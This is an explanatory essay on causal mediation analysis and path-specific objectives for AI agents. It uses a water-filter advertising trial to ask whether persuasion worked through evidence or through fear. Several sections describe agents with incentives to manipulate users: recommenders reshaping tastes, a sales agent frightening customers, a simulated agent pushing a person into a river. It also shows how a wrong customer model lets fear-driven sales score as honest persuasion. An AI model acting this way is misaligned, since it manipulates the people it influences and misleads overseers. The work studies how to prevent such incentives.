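# Identifying Which Cognitive Process Mediated an Influence from Observed Human Behavior

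## The question and the causal terms needed to state it

A message can change what a person does through more than one mental process. It may give the person evidence from which they reason to a new belief, or it may make them anxious, angry or hopeful, and the visible act can be the same either way. Statisticians treat telling these processes apart as part of mediation analysis, the study of how a cause produces its effect. The problem also draws on a long debate among psychologists and philosophers about what emotions are and how they affect judgment. It arises in AI safety too, where some researchers want to build agents that influence people only in acceptable ways. Such an agent would have to work out, from a learned model of people, how much of an influence came through each process.

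### Two models behind one result

Suppose a company that sells water filters randomly assigns people to see either its old advertising message or a new one. The new message quotes a laboratory result about lead in tap water and shows a worried parent at a kitchen sink. Of the people who see the old message, 20% buy a filter, compared with 50% of those who see the new one. Because the assignment was random, the company can attribute the rise of 30 percentage points to the new message.

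In model 1, the new message raises the share of people who accept the laboratory result from 20% to 50%, and exactly those people buy. In model 2, it raises the share who feel anxious from 20% to 50%, and exactly the anxious people buy. The trial produces identical data under both models, yet the effect through evidence is 30 percentage points in model 1 and zero in model 2. Adding participants would not distinguish the models, since both predict purchase rates of 20% and 50% at any sample size.

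### Graphs, interventions and mediators

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it may affect directly. In the graph for the filter trial, arrows run from the message to belief (whether the person accepts the laboratory result) and to anxiety, and from both of these to the purchase. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the graph, such as temperament or an earlier scare about water. Both models fit this graph because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. The equation for the purchase leaves out anxiety in model 1 and belief in model 2.

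An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. Assigning the message by lottery is an intervention on the message, but nobody in the trial intervened on belief or anxiety. If the company could keep everyone calm while showing the new message, purchases would stay at 50% in model 1 and fall to zero in model 2.

Belief and anxiety are mediators here, meaning variables through which a cause produces part or all of its effect. They are also latent variables, which nobody observes directly, so the company has to infer them from proxies. A proxy is an observed but error-prone indicator, such as a survey answer or a facial expression. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* that researchers almost always measure mediators with error, and they work out conditions under which proxies can stand in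 for the hidden variable.

As Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects*, an effect is "direct" only relative to a model. An analyst who includes belief in the graph but omits anxiety will draw an arrow straight from message to purchase, and that arrow will represent any influence that passes through anxiety, habit or anything else the analyst omitted.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

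To work out how much of the 30 points was due to belief, we need to know what would have happened if the messages could not act through anxiety. An obvious way is to fix anxiety at the same level for everybody and compare the two messages. Statisticians call the result a controlled direct effect. It can differ with the level chosen, and it may have little to do with how people actually behave. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated with a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug has a direct effect on this patient if aspirin is fixed at a positive dose, but none if aspirin is kept at zero, the dose the patient would take without the drug.

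Pearl's alternative is to hold the mediator, person by person, at the value it would have had without the change. Write Y(new) for what a person does under the new message, 1 for buying and 0 for not buying, and A(old) for the anxiety that the same person would have felt under the old message. Then Y(new, A(old)) is the person's action under the new message with the anxiety of the old one. This is a nested counterfactual, one what-if inside another, and nobody ever lives through it. Pearl's two definitions, averaged over people, are:

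- natural direct effect = average of Y(new, A(old)) − Y(old)
- natural indirect effect = average of Y(old, A(new)) − Y(old)

When anxiety is the mediator, the "direct" effect includes every route that avoids anxiety. In the filter graph, the only such route runs through belief, so the natural direct effect is the effect through evidence. It is 50 − 20 = 30 points in model 1 and 20 − 20 = 0 points in model 2.

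The two parts add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. Suppose the people who accept the laboratory result are the same people who become anxious, and they make up 20% of the audience under the old message and 50% under the new. Buying might require both acceptance and anxiety, or either might be enough. The total effect is 30 percentage points in every row below.

| What makes people buy | Belief as under new message, anxiety as under old | Belief as under old message, anxiety as under new |
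| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting the evidence (model 1) | +30 | 0 |
| Anxiety (model 2) | 0 | +30 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | +30 | +30 |

Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from the new message back to the old. Where people need both states to buy, the indirect effect is zero and the reverse direct effect is −30, because those purchases are lost when belief reverts and anxiety stays. An analyst can also make the parts add up by switching one route first and the other second, which is how Ghassami and colleagues split the total, but the split then depends on the order. If buying takes both states, all 30 points go to the route switched last, and if either state is enough, they go to the route switched first. So even someone who knows every equation in the model may need a convention to give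 a single answer about how much of an effect ran along each route.

Pearl credits the statisticians James Robins and Sander Greenland with observing that a trial on two separate groups does not generally yield natural effects, however well the experimenter measures the mediator. To learn how anxious a member of the new-message group would have been under the old message, the experimenter would have to show that person the old message too. Testing the same people twice is rarely feasible, and in persuasion studies the first message may well change how people respond to the second.

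### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines this for a class of causal models that share one graph. The quantity must be uniquely computable from the known probability distributions in any model of the class. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is therefore enough to give two models with the same graph and the same data but different values for the quantity. Models 1 and 2 are such a pair for the effect through evidence.

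Whether the models can be distinguished always depends on the available data. Purchase rates under two messages are not enough, but purchase rates among people whom an experimenter has kept calm would be.

### Paths that run through belief and emotion in turn

The filter graph so far has no arrow from belief to anxiety. Most people would want to draw one, because believing that there is lead in the water is a good reason to be anxious about it. Adding the arrow allows another account of the trial, in which the new message raises acceptance of the laboratory result from 20% to 50%, everyone who accepts the result becomes anxious, and the anxious people buy. The whole 30-point effect then starts with the evidence and passes through anxiety. Holding anxiety at its old level removes the effect, as it does in model 2, where the evidence did nothing.

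Pearl defined the path-specific effect for graphs like this. It is the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen paths while all other paths behave as they would under a baseline, which here is the old message. In the calculation, each arrow on a chosen path carries the value its source variable takes as the change moves along the path, while every other arrow carries the value its source variable would have had under the old message.

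For the path message → belief → purchase alone, belief responds to the new message, and the equation for the purchase uses the new belief and the old anxiety. The effect is zero in the account where belief causes anxiety and anxiety causes buying. For the path message → belief → anxiety → purchase, the equation for anxiety uses the new belief, and the equation for the purchase uses the resulting anxiety and the old belief. The effect along this path is 30 points. Pearl noted that effects along the longer path are not identifiable in general, even when the background factors behind the different variables are independent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) nevertheless builds on the definition, with training objectives that reward an agent only for effects along permitted paths.

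Paths can also have opposite effects on the same outcome. Weinberger discusses the standard case, a contraceptive pill that promotes thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but also makes it less likely by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. An advertisement could win some buyers with its evidence and frighten off just as many with its tone, in which case the trial would show a total effect of zero.

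### Inference and affect, and the disputed border between them

Inference here means that a message gives evidence that changes a person's belief, and the changed belief changes their action. Affect means that a message changes a person's action by changing their emotion or mood. Emotions are typically about something, as when a person is angry about a remark. Moods are more diffuse and can last a whole day without any clear object.

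Many theorists would object to drawing the line there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the nature of emotions as highly controversial and reports a continuing debate over whether they make people more or less rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) sorts theories by whether they take emotions to be feelings, evaluations or motivations. Some evaluative theories hold that an emotion *is* an evaluation, and others that an evaluation *causes* it. If fear is the judgment that something is dangerous, a fearful buyer and a buyer who has judged the water dangerous may have taken the same route. If the judgment causes the fear, they may be at two stages of the same route.

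People can justify their emotions, which is hard to explain if emotions are bare feelings, though that view gives the cleanest border. Someone can defend their anger by pointing to an insulting tone of voice, whereas nobody can defend the taste of chocolate that way. An anxious filter buyer can likewise justify their anxiety by pointing to the lead.

Feelings also influence beliefs. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, argues that people use their feelings much as they use any other evidence. In an experiment that Schwarz ran with Gerald Clore in 1983, participants described a happy or a sad event from their lives and then rated how satisfied they were with life as a whole. The experimenters told some of them that the room they were sitting in might make people feel depressed. Sadness did not lower the ratings of participants who could blame it on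 the room. In a companion telephone study, people reported less satisfaction on rainy days than on sunny ones, but not when the interviewer had first asked about the weather. If sadness had worked simply by calling up sad memories, mentioning the room or the weather should have changed little. Schwarz concludes that the path from feeling to judgment was "inferential". However, the pattern appeared only for bad moods, and later experiments contradicted Schwarz and Clore's first explanation of that asymmetry, so the evidence is weaker for good moods.

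Schwarz distinguishes feelings aroused by the object being judged from feelings with an unrelated source. The first kind carries information about a person's response to the object, but people are bad at telling the two apart. A buyer made uneasy by ominous music may conclude that the water is unsafe and buy for that reason. This counts as affect under the definitions above, because the belief did not change through evidence in the message. A buyer who accepts the laboratory result, becomes anxious and then buys fits both definitions. Researchers must decide how to classify such mixed paths before they can quantify either process's influence.

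### Occurrence, average effect and the single case

Three questions about a mental process are easy to confuse: whether it occurred, whether it mediated the effect on average, and whether it mediated the effect in a particular person on a particular occasion.

Showing that a process occurred is not enough to show that it mediated the influence. Suppose that in model 1 the new message also makes half the audience anxious, but the anxiety has no influence on what anyone buys. A perfect measure of anxiety would detect it in all of those people, but the effect through anxiety would still be zero.

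Population averages of natural and path-specific effects address the question about the average. Even a full answer to that question can leave individual purchases unexplained. Suppose 15 of the 30 points ran through belief in some customers and the other 15 through anxiety in others. Those figures don't show which group a given customer belongs to.

We cannot even be certain that the new message made a difference to any particular buyer. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) studies the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a person who saw the message and bought would not have bought without it. If 20% of people buy without the message and 50% buy with it, the paper's bounds put this probability between 60% and 100%. The lower figure, (50 − 20) / 50, is exact if the message never deters anyone from buying. The upper figure holds if the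 message deters all of the 20% who would have bought anyway, because then none of the 50% who buy after seeing it would have bought without it.

Data on mediators may narrow such a range only slightly. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, consider a medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, and a healthy child, Ann, who took it. From these facts alone, the chance that Ann owes her health to the medicine lies between 50% and 100%. Suppose the medicine works through a single chain of yes-or-no steps, all alike, and a doctor sees that every step was positive in Ann's case. Even if the chain is arbitrarily long, the range may shrink only to 58% to 100%. In the most favorable kind of chain, observing one step fixes the probability at two thirds. Some negative findings are more decisive and reduce the probability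 to zero.

The filter case is asymmetric in the same way. If evidence influences only people who accept it, then learning that a buyer never accepted the laboratory result rules out inference from that result as the cause of the purchase. Learning that the buyer did accept it doesn't establish that the inference caused the purchase, because the same person might have bought anyway.

Kawakami and Tian (2024), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, combine the analysis of single cases with the analysis of separate routes. They start with the people whose behavior the cause changes, which in the filter trial means those who would buy under the new message but not under the old one. With anxiety as the mediator, a person's case counts as indirect if the old message plus the new anxiety would have been enough to make that person buy, and as direct otherwise. The two shares are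 never negative and add up to the whole. However, the definition fixes in advance how interactions are classified. When a purchase requires both belief and anxiety, every case counts as direct, although the anxiety was just as necessary. *Decomposition of Probabilities of Causation with Two Mediators* (Kawakami and Tian, 2025) extends the method to graphs with two mediators, such as one with belief and emotion as separate variables.

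## Path-specific objectives and the model of the person they require

Suppose the filter company lets an AI agent choose its messages and rewards the agent for every sale. If frightening people sells filters, training will push the agent toward frightening messages, although nobody asked for them. The company could subtract a penalty for fear, but it would then have to decide how much fear of lead is too much. A path-specific objective avoids that decision by still rewarding sales but giving the agent no credit for those that come about through fear.

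Farquhar and colleagues proposed this kind of objective for any part of the world that designers would prefer an agent leave alone. Applying it to a person's mental processes is harder, because the agent can exclude effects produced through fear only if it has a correct model of what fear does.

### Delicate state and the incentive to control it

The proposal divides the agent's environment into a robust part and a delicate part. A part is delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers cannot easily specify a reward for it. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible states, as with political views, or perhaps nobody trusts the designers to write one. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading agent would profit from moving a market price. The agent may also be able to tamper with the mechanism that delivers the reward. A part is manipulable if deliberate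 action on it can easily do harm.

An agent can have an incentive to influence a delicate variable, such as a user's tastes, even when its reward leaves that variable out. For example, a recommender system that is rewarded for each click has an incentive to change its users' tastes if predictable tastes bring more clicks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive and defines it with a nested counterfactual. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, the expected reward would change if X were set to the value it would take under some action d, while the agent's actual choice determined everything else. This is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with X as the mediator and the agent's reward as the outcome.

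A causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with special nodes for the agent's decision and its reward, is also enough to test whether the agent could have a control incentive on a variable X. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward, the agent cannot have that incentive. If such a path exists, at least one model with that graph contains the incentive, but the graph alone does not show how strong it is.

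Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender and find a path through the user's opinions. They add that emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system might gain clicks by showing posts that arouse strong emotions. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. That model must predict what the user would have clicked without the influence of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the system showed only that post.

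### Scoring an action with the delicate state held at its baseline

Farquhar and colleagues turn that remedy into a general recipe. To score a possible action a, the designers first pick a baseline action b and assume some policy for the agent's later choices. They estimate Z(b), the values that the delicate state would take over time under the baseline. Then they calculate the reward that a would bring if the delicate state took those values and everything else responded to a as usual:

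- score of a = average of U(a, Z(b)) − U(b)

The subtracted term is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action is best. In the graph, the calculation amounts to deleting every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's action or the robust state. No path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so by the graphical test the incentive is gone.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of estimating Z(b):

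- **Policy baseline.** Imagine a trustworthy policy acting in the agent's place and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it.
- **State baseline.** Apply a rule for how the delicate state usually develops from its present value.
- **Fixed state.** Assume that the delicate state stays as it is.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires simulating the whole system. The state baseline requires knowing the natural trend, and the fixed state makes sense only if little would change anyway. Whichever method the designers use, the estimate must not depend on the action under consideration, or the incentive would return.

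### Two simulated tests

In the first test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing gains nothing in that calculation, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues also computed a corrected score that subtracts 11 for pushing, which gives the ordinary agent −1 and the path-specific agent 1. The path-specific agent never received this penalty in training.

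They then made the path-specific agent fallible, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, then takes the short path and collects the 10 points. Its average reward rises to 1.43, and its corrected score falls to 0.9. The objective removes the incentive to push people in, but the agent can still profit when someone is already in the river. Similarly, a sales agent with no incentive to frighten customers could still tailor its messages to customers who arrive frightened.

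The second test simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks choose what each user sees. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favors networks that make users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, because winning loyalty through good service seemed harmless.

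Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline, based on hypothetical random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the usual rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, however. Even recommending articles completely at random caused some drift, because users came to like what they saw. An accurate system repeatedly shows a user the same topics, which shifts preferences faster whether or not the system has an incentive to shift them.

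The method therefore needs a further condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A delicate state is stable if an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to change it harmfully as a side effect. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people withstand influences from many directions. But they note that this could fail if the content that most interests a user, given their current outlook, happens to be the content that radicalizes them. One bad example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but how to prove that a state is stable remains an open problem.

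Fear seems unlikely to be stable, because the best evidence of a danger is often also the most frightening. An agent that earns credit only for persuading with evidence may therefore still alarm people. If two messages contain the same evidence and change belief equally, but one includes a terrifying picture, the agent scores them equally and has no reason to prefer the calmer one.

### What the agent's model of a customer must contain

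To apply the method to inference and affect, let anxiety be the delicate state and belief part of the robust state. This already departs from the original proposal, which gives political beliefs as an example of something delicate. Farquhar and colleagues would fence off a person's views as a whole, but here the fence runs between two states of one mind. The score of the new message is then its natural direct effect on purchases, with anxiety as the mediator. Computing it takes a model of the customer with the following parts:

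1. The variables. Belief and anxiety have to be separate. If the model has a single variable for "concern about water", the agent cannot hold one constant while the other changes.
2. The arrows, including any between belief and anxiety. Deleting the arrows into anxiety also deletes the one from belief, so a message that gives people a sound reason to worry earns nothing if the worry is what makes them buy.
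3. The response of belief and of anxiety to each message.
4. The effect of belief and anxiety on purchases, including combinations that the agent may seldom see, such as people who accept the result and stay calm.
5. The baseline values, meaning how anxious these customers would have been under the old message.

Farquhar and colleagues list difficulties that correspond closely to these requirements. They call the first "graph discovery" and admit that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for causal influence diagrams in general, but point out that many of the causal relationships follow from how engineers designed the agent and its objective. This helps somewhat when the delicate state is a reward mechanism that engineers built, but nobody designed the customer's mind, so its causal relationships cannot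 be derived from a design.

The second difficulty, causal estimation, is working out how belief and anxiety respond and how they affect purchases. Farquhar and colleagues write that experiments cannot identify the effects their objective uses, except over a single time step. The obstacle is a "recanting witness", a variable that passes influence along both a permitted and a forbidden path. In the filter example, belief is a recanting witness if it affects purchases both directly and through anxiety. They answer that a simulation can supply the missing quantities. This works for a simulated ice-cream path because the programmer wrote the equations. But a simulation of a customer contains only equations that somebody has assumed or learned, and the agent was supposed to discover those equations.

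They also say that the designers must observe at least part of the delicate state, which can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs. If some of the state is hidden from the agent, a designer who knows the hidden part can still do the calculation, but with anxiety, the designer may know no more than the agent. The last item on their list is the moral choice of what counts as delicate. Even with an accurate model of the customer, someone must decide whether fear of lead is an improper means of influence or a reasonable response to the facts.

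### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose model 2 of the filter trial is true, so people buy out of anxiety, but the agent has learned model 1, in which they buy because they accept the evidence. When it holds anxiety at its old level, the agent still predicts the full rise in purchases and gives the new message a score of 30 percentage points. The correct score is zero, because the whole rise came through anxiety, the route that the designers told the agent to ignore.

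Further training can make this worse. Suppose the agent tries a third message, with the same laboratory result and a picture of a child in a hospital bed, and 70% of people buy. An agent that infers belief from purchases will conclude that 70% now accept the evidence. It will raise the score to 50 points and send the third message from then on, and it would record a steady improvement in honest persuasion even if the picture caused the extra purchases.

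The opposite mistake is also harmful. If people buy because of the evidence but the agent attributes their purchases to anxiety, an honest message scores zero, and the agent has no incentive to choose it over the old advertisement.

Farquhar and colleagues are right that even an inaccurate estimate of the baseline removes the control incentive, because the modified graph has no path through the delicate state. But this guarantee applies to a point in the agent's graph, which may not match the customer's actual mental state. In the example, the point labeled "anxiety" has no influence on the score, while the point labeled "belief" rises and falls with the customer's actual fear. The agent therefore still has an incentive to raise that fear.

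### Whether a capable agent would have the right model anyway

One might hope that the problem solves itself as agents improve, since an agent could hardly influence people well without understanding them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives this hope formal support by proving that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Critics of causal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation doubt that anyone can learn the causal models these definitions need, but the paper concludes from its theorem that sufficiently capable agents already have such models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reviews work that uses causal models to define when an AI system is honest, deceptive or manipulative, and to stop recommenders from polarizing their users' politics.

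The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and has a known reward function. A local intervention changes a variable in the environment by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, for example by setting it to a constant or swapping yes and no. The agent learns which intervention, or random mixture of interventions, has taken place and chooses a policy. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret is zero for all mixtures of local interventions, then in almost all environments the agent's policies determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the reward, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small instead of zero, the policies determine an approximate model, and the error grows in proportion to the regret.

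Choices alone can reveal an agent's implicit estimates of what its actions do, if an observer finds the point where the agent switches from one action to another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. At the switching point, the treatments' expected benefits must be equal, and that equation can be solved for the agent's estimates of their effects.

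*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a numerical example. An agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing a variable A, which is either 0 or 1 and may depend on another variable, B. The experimenter sets B to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets A itself to 1. Let p be the unknown probability that A is 0 when B is 0. Guessing 0 then earns qp points on average and guessing 1 earns 1 − qp, so the two are equal when q = 1/(2p). An optimal agent switches its guess at q = 5/7, so p = 0.7. Repeating the procedure with B set to 1 gives a different probability for A, which shows that B influences A.

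The experimenter in this example set A directly. If A were a customer's anxiety, someone would have to set the anxiety without changing the belief, and the agent would then have to choose well. An agent that did so across all such changes would have the right model, but the theorem assumes this ability and does not explain how an agent could acquire it. An agent that learns only from messages and sales never encounters such changes, and it can choose well without them because the new message is the better choice under both models. The models would recommend different actions if something calmed the whole audience and the new message cost slightly more to send. Under model 1, the extra sales could still justify the cost, whereas under model 2 nobody would buy and the agent should send the cheaper message. Without cases like this in training, an agent can sell as well as possible with the wrong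 model.

Persuasion also falls outside the 2024 theorem for a more basic reason, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the reward. This assumption holds for a forecaster but not for a persuader, whose message earns its reward by changing the customer's state. Richens and Everitt expected that others could drop the assumption, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) does so.

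The conditions in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop version still leave much of the filter problem unsolved. The analyst must know the full list of variables, the reward function, and how the variables directly downstream of the action respond to it. The agent must choose optimally under every mixture of local interventions. In the filter graph, the variables directly downstream of the message are belief and anxiety, so their algorithm would take as given how each message changes them. That is the third item on the list of things the agent needs to learn.

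In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from a different ability, achieving many goals in one unchanging environment. They prove that an agent that reliably completes long sequences of subgoals must contain a model of how likely each next state is, given the present state and an action. The longer the sequences, the more accurate the model must be. In tests on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions, the model they extracted was accurate on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

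This proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would otherwise have to learn about latent variables. Even with full observation, the model need not show which variable causes the other when both change in the same step, as belief and anxiety could. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can pursue immediate results optimally without any information about how its actions change the world. An agent that sends one message and is rewarded for the next purchase is close to that case.

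*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that see only part of their environment. To predict their observations well on average, these agents must remember any difference between past events that calls for a different confident prediction. But different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. The goal of selling filters does not test the difference between Models 1 and 2.

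Nayebi also proves that knowing exactly what each action would do is not, in general, enough to determine what would have happened in the same case under two different actions. The path-specific score depends on a similar comparison because it is a nested counterfactual. An agent could perfectly forecast sales for every message it could send and still need further assumptions to compute the score.

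A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two further objections to the 2024 theorem. The procedure recovers causal relations among variables the analyst has chosen, which may not be the right ones for describing a mind. The theorem also assumes that the agent learns of each intervention directly, whereas a real agent must detect it through its senses. For example, no one tells a sales agent when a customer has become calmer for reasons unrelated to the message.

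The agent might try to run the missing experiments itself. It could send the same laboratory result in a soothing tone and in an alarming one, and treat the tone as an intervention on anxiety. But customers may take a soothing tone as a sign that the danger is small, in which case the tone also changes belief. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that if we interpret an action as an intervention on whichever variables make the model correct, no result of any action could prove the model wrong. The agent would therefore need separate evidence that the tone changed anxiety but not belief.

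Learning from many tasks at once is a more promising way to acquire the right variables. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove in *When do neural networks learn world models?* that networks trained on many tasks recover the latent variables behind their data under mild assumptions, provided the networks are biased toward functions that are simple in a particular mathematical sense. The result is sensitive to the network's architecture. A sales agent that also had to predict who sends a water sample to a laboratory, or who returns the filter a week later, would face tasks on which belief and anxiety might lead to different behavior.

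How well this would work with real people is uncertain. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensor readings, with few interventions, was "practically intractable". An agent that reads customers' messages and clicks faces a similar problem, because the people who accept the laboratory result will often be anxious too, and most messages that change whether they accept it will also change how anxious they are.

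## Mathematical conditions for recovering a hidden mediator

Statisticians have worked out what someone must observe and assume to calculate how much of an effect passed through a mediator such as anxiety. No experiment can test one of these assumptions, even if the experimenter can see exactly who is anxious. Several more assumptions are needed when the only evidence of anxiety is what people say and do.

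### When anxiety is visible

Suppose the filter company runs a second trial with two other messages, again assigns people by lottery, and can somehow see who is anxious. 20% of people are anxious under the old message and 70% under the new one. Among people who see the new message, 90% of the anxious and 30% of the calm buy a filter, or 72% overall.

To find the effect through anxiety, the company needs the average of Y(new, A(old)), the purchase rate under the new message with the anxiety of the old one. Pearl's mediation formula takes purchase rates from the people who saw the new message and anxiety rates from the people who saw the old one:

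- average of Y(new, A(old)) = P(buy | new, anxious) × P(anxious | old) + P(buy | new, calm) × P(calm | old)

The result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. Raising anxiety from its old level to its new one increases purchases from 42% to 72%, so anxiety mediates 30 percentage points of the effect. If 25% of people buy under the old message, the total effect is 47 points, and the other 17 do not depend on the change in anxiety.

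The lottery guarantees only some of the formula's assumptions. It assigned messages at random, so the two groups do not differ systematically in temperament or need, but it did not assign anxiety at random. Parents of babies may be both easier to alarm about lead and more likely to buy a filter regardless of anxiety. If so, the formula's estimate of anxiety's effect will include purchases that parenthood caused. The company can compare parents with parents if it has recorded who has a baby, but it can't do this for traits it never recorded. Each message group must also include both anxious and calm people, or there may be no purchase rate to carry over.

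*Proximal mediation analysis* (Dukes, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2023) shows that two proxies of an unrecorded trait can sometimes make up for its absence. In its example, a job training program may have reduced crime by getting people into work, and the unrecorded trait is motivation, which could affect both employment and crime. The method assumes that the researcher observes the mediator and that the proxies neither affect the mediator nor depend on it. If the mediator is anxiety, a worried reply depends on it and so could not serve as one of these proxies.

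### The cross-world assumption

Suppose the company could also control anxiety and ran a trial with four groups, one for each combination of message and emotional state. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) explain in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that if people the company made anxious buy at a different rate from people who became anxious on their own, something hidden affects both anxiety and purchases.

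The formula also assumes cross-world independence, which means that what a person would do under the new message, at any given level of anxiety, is unrelated to how anxious that person would have been under the old message. Nobody can see both messages for the first time, so the four-group trial cannot test this assumption. According to Dukes and colleagues, no study design can verify or guarantee it.

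Robins and colleagues use two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, to show how the assumption can fail. In one study, people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. In the other, a lottery determines who takes it, and a clinic offers treatment to anyone who suffers side effects. People's willingness to accept medical care affects who takes the drug in the first study and who accepts the clinic's treatment in the second. Because this willingness never affects both drug-taking and eyesight in the same study, except through the drug, an analyst would find no sign of a hidden common cause, yet the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

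The same thing could happen to the filter company. Suppose half the audience distrusts companies. The old message alarms exactly these people, and nobody buys after seeing it. The new message has a picture that alarms a random half of the audience, and people buy if they are alarmed and trust the company, so 25% buy. Half of the alarmed people buy whether the picture or an experimenter alarmed them, so the four-group trial reveals no problem. The formula gives an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for Y(new, A(old)), which would mean that none of the effect ran through anxiety. The true average is zero, because everyone the old message alarms distrusts the company and would not buy, so the whole effect ran through anxiety.

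Someone who accepts every assumption except cross-world independence can still calculate limits on the mediated effect. In the second trial, the formulas from Robins and colleagues give an average of Y(new, A(old)) between 20% and 50%, so the effect through anxiety is between 22 and 52 percentage points. The upper limit of 50% is reached if all of the 20% who would be anxious under the old message would buy if anxious, and the 30% who would buy if calm are all among the other 80%.

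Robins and colleagues prefer a question that an experiment can answer. They split the cause into components, such as the nicotine in a cigarette and everything else in it. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette does not affect blood pressure. Then a smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes is in the state that the nested counterfactual describes, and a trial of such cigarettes could test the formula's prediction.

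The filter company could likewise send the laboratory result without the picture. The formula predicts the outcome only if the picture works solely through anxiety and the result has no effect on anxiety, but a result about lead probably does affect anxiety. If the company runs the trial anyway, it will learn the effect of the picture, which may differ from the effect of anxiety.

### When belief also feeds anxiety

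If accepting the laboratory result makes people anxious, belief can be a recanting witness. In the test that Avin and colleagues devised, this is a variable, other than the cause itself, that meets three conditions:

- a permitted path leads from the cause to the variable
- a permitted path leads from the variable to the outcome
- a forbidden path also leads from the variable to the outcome

If there is such a variable, no experiments on the variables in the graph can identify the effect along the permitted paths. If there is none, experiments can identify it, provided that the background factors behind different variables are independent. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the test with a stray "no" that reverses it, although the example they add fits the original.)

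Avin and colleagues illustrate the test with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics that patients take for it, so no experiment can isolate the part of AZT's effect that involves antibiotics. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so experiments can isolate the part that involves painkillers.

Suppose the filter company permits the path message → belief → purchase and forbids every path through anxiety, including message → belief → anxiety → purchase. Belief meets all three conditions. To calculate the permitted effect, the company must use belief's new value for its direct effect on the purchase and its old value for its effect on anxiety, so it must know how the two values are related in the same person.

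A proof by Avin and colleagues uses two models that give the same results in every experiment but differ on this point. In the filter trial, the models would correspond to two audiences, each made up of three equal groups. In both audiences, a third of people accept the laboratory result under the old message and two thirds accept it under the new one.

| | Group 1 accepts the result | Group 2 accepts the result | Group 3 accepts the result |
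| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady audience | under both messages | under the new message only | under neither message |
| Volatile audience | under the old message only | under the new message only | under the new message only |

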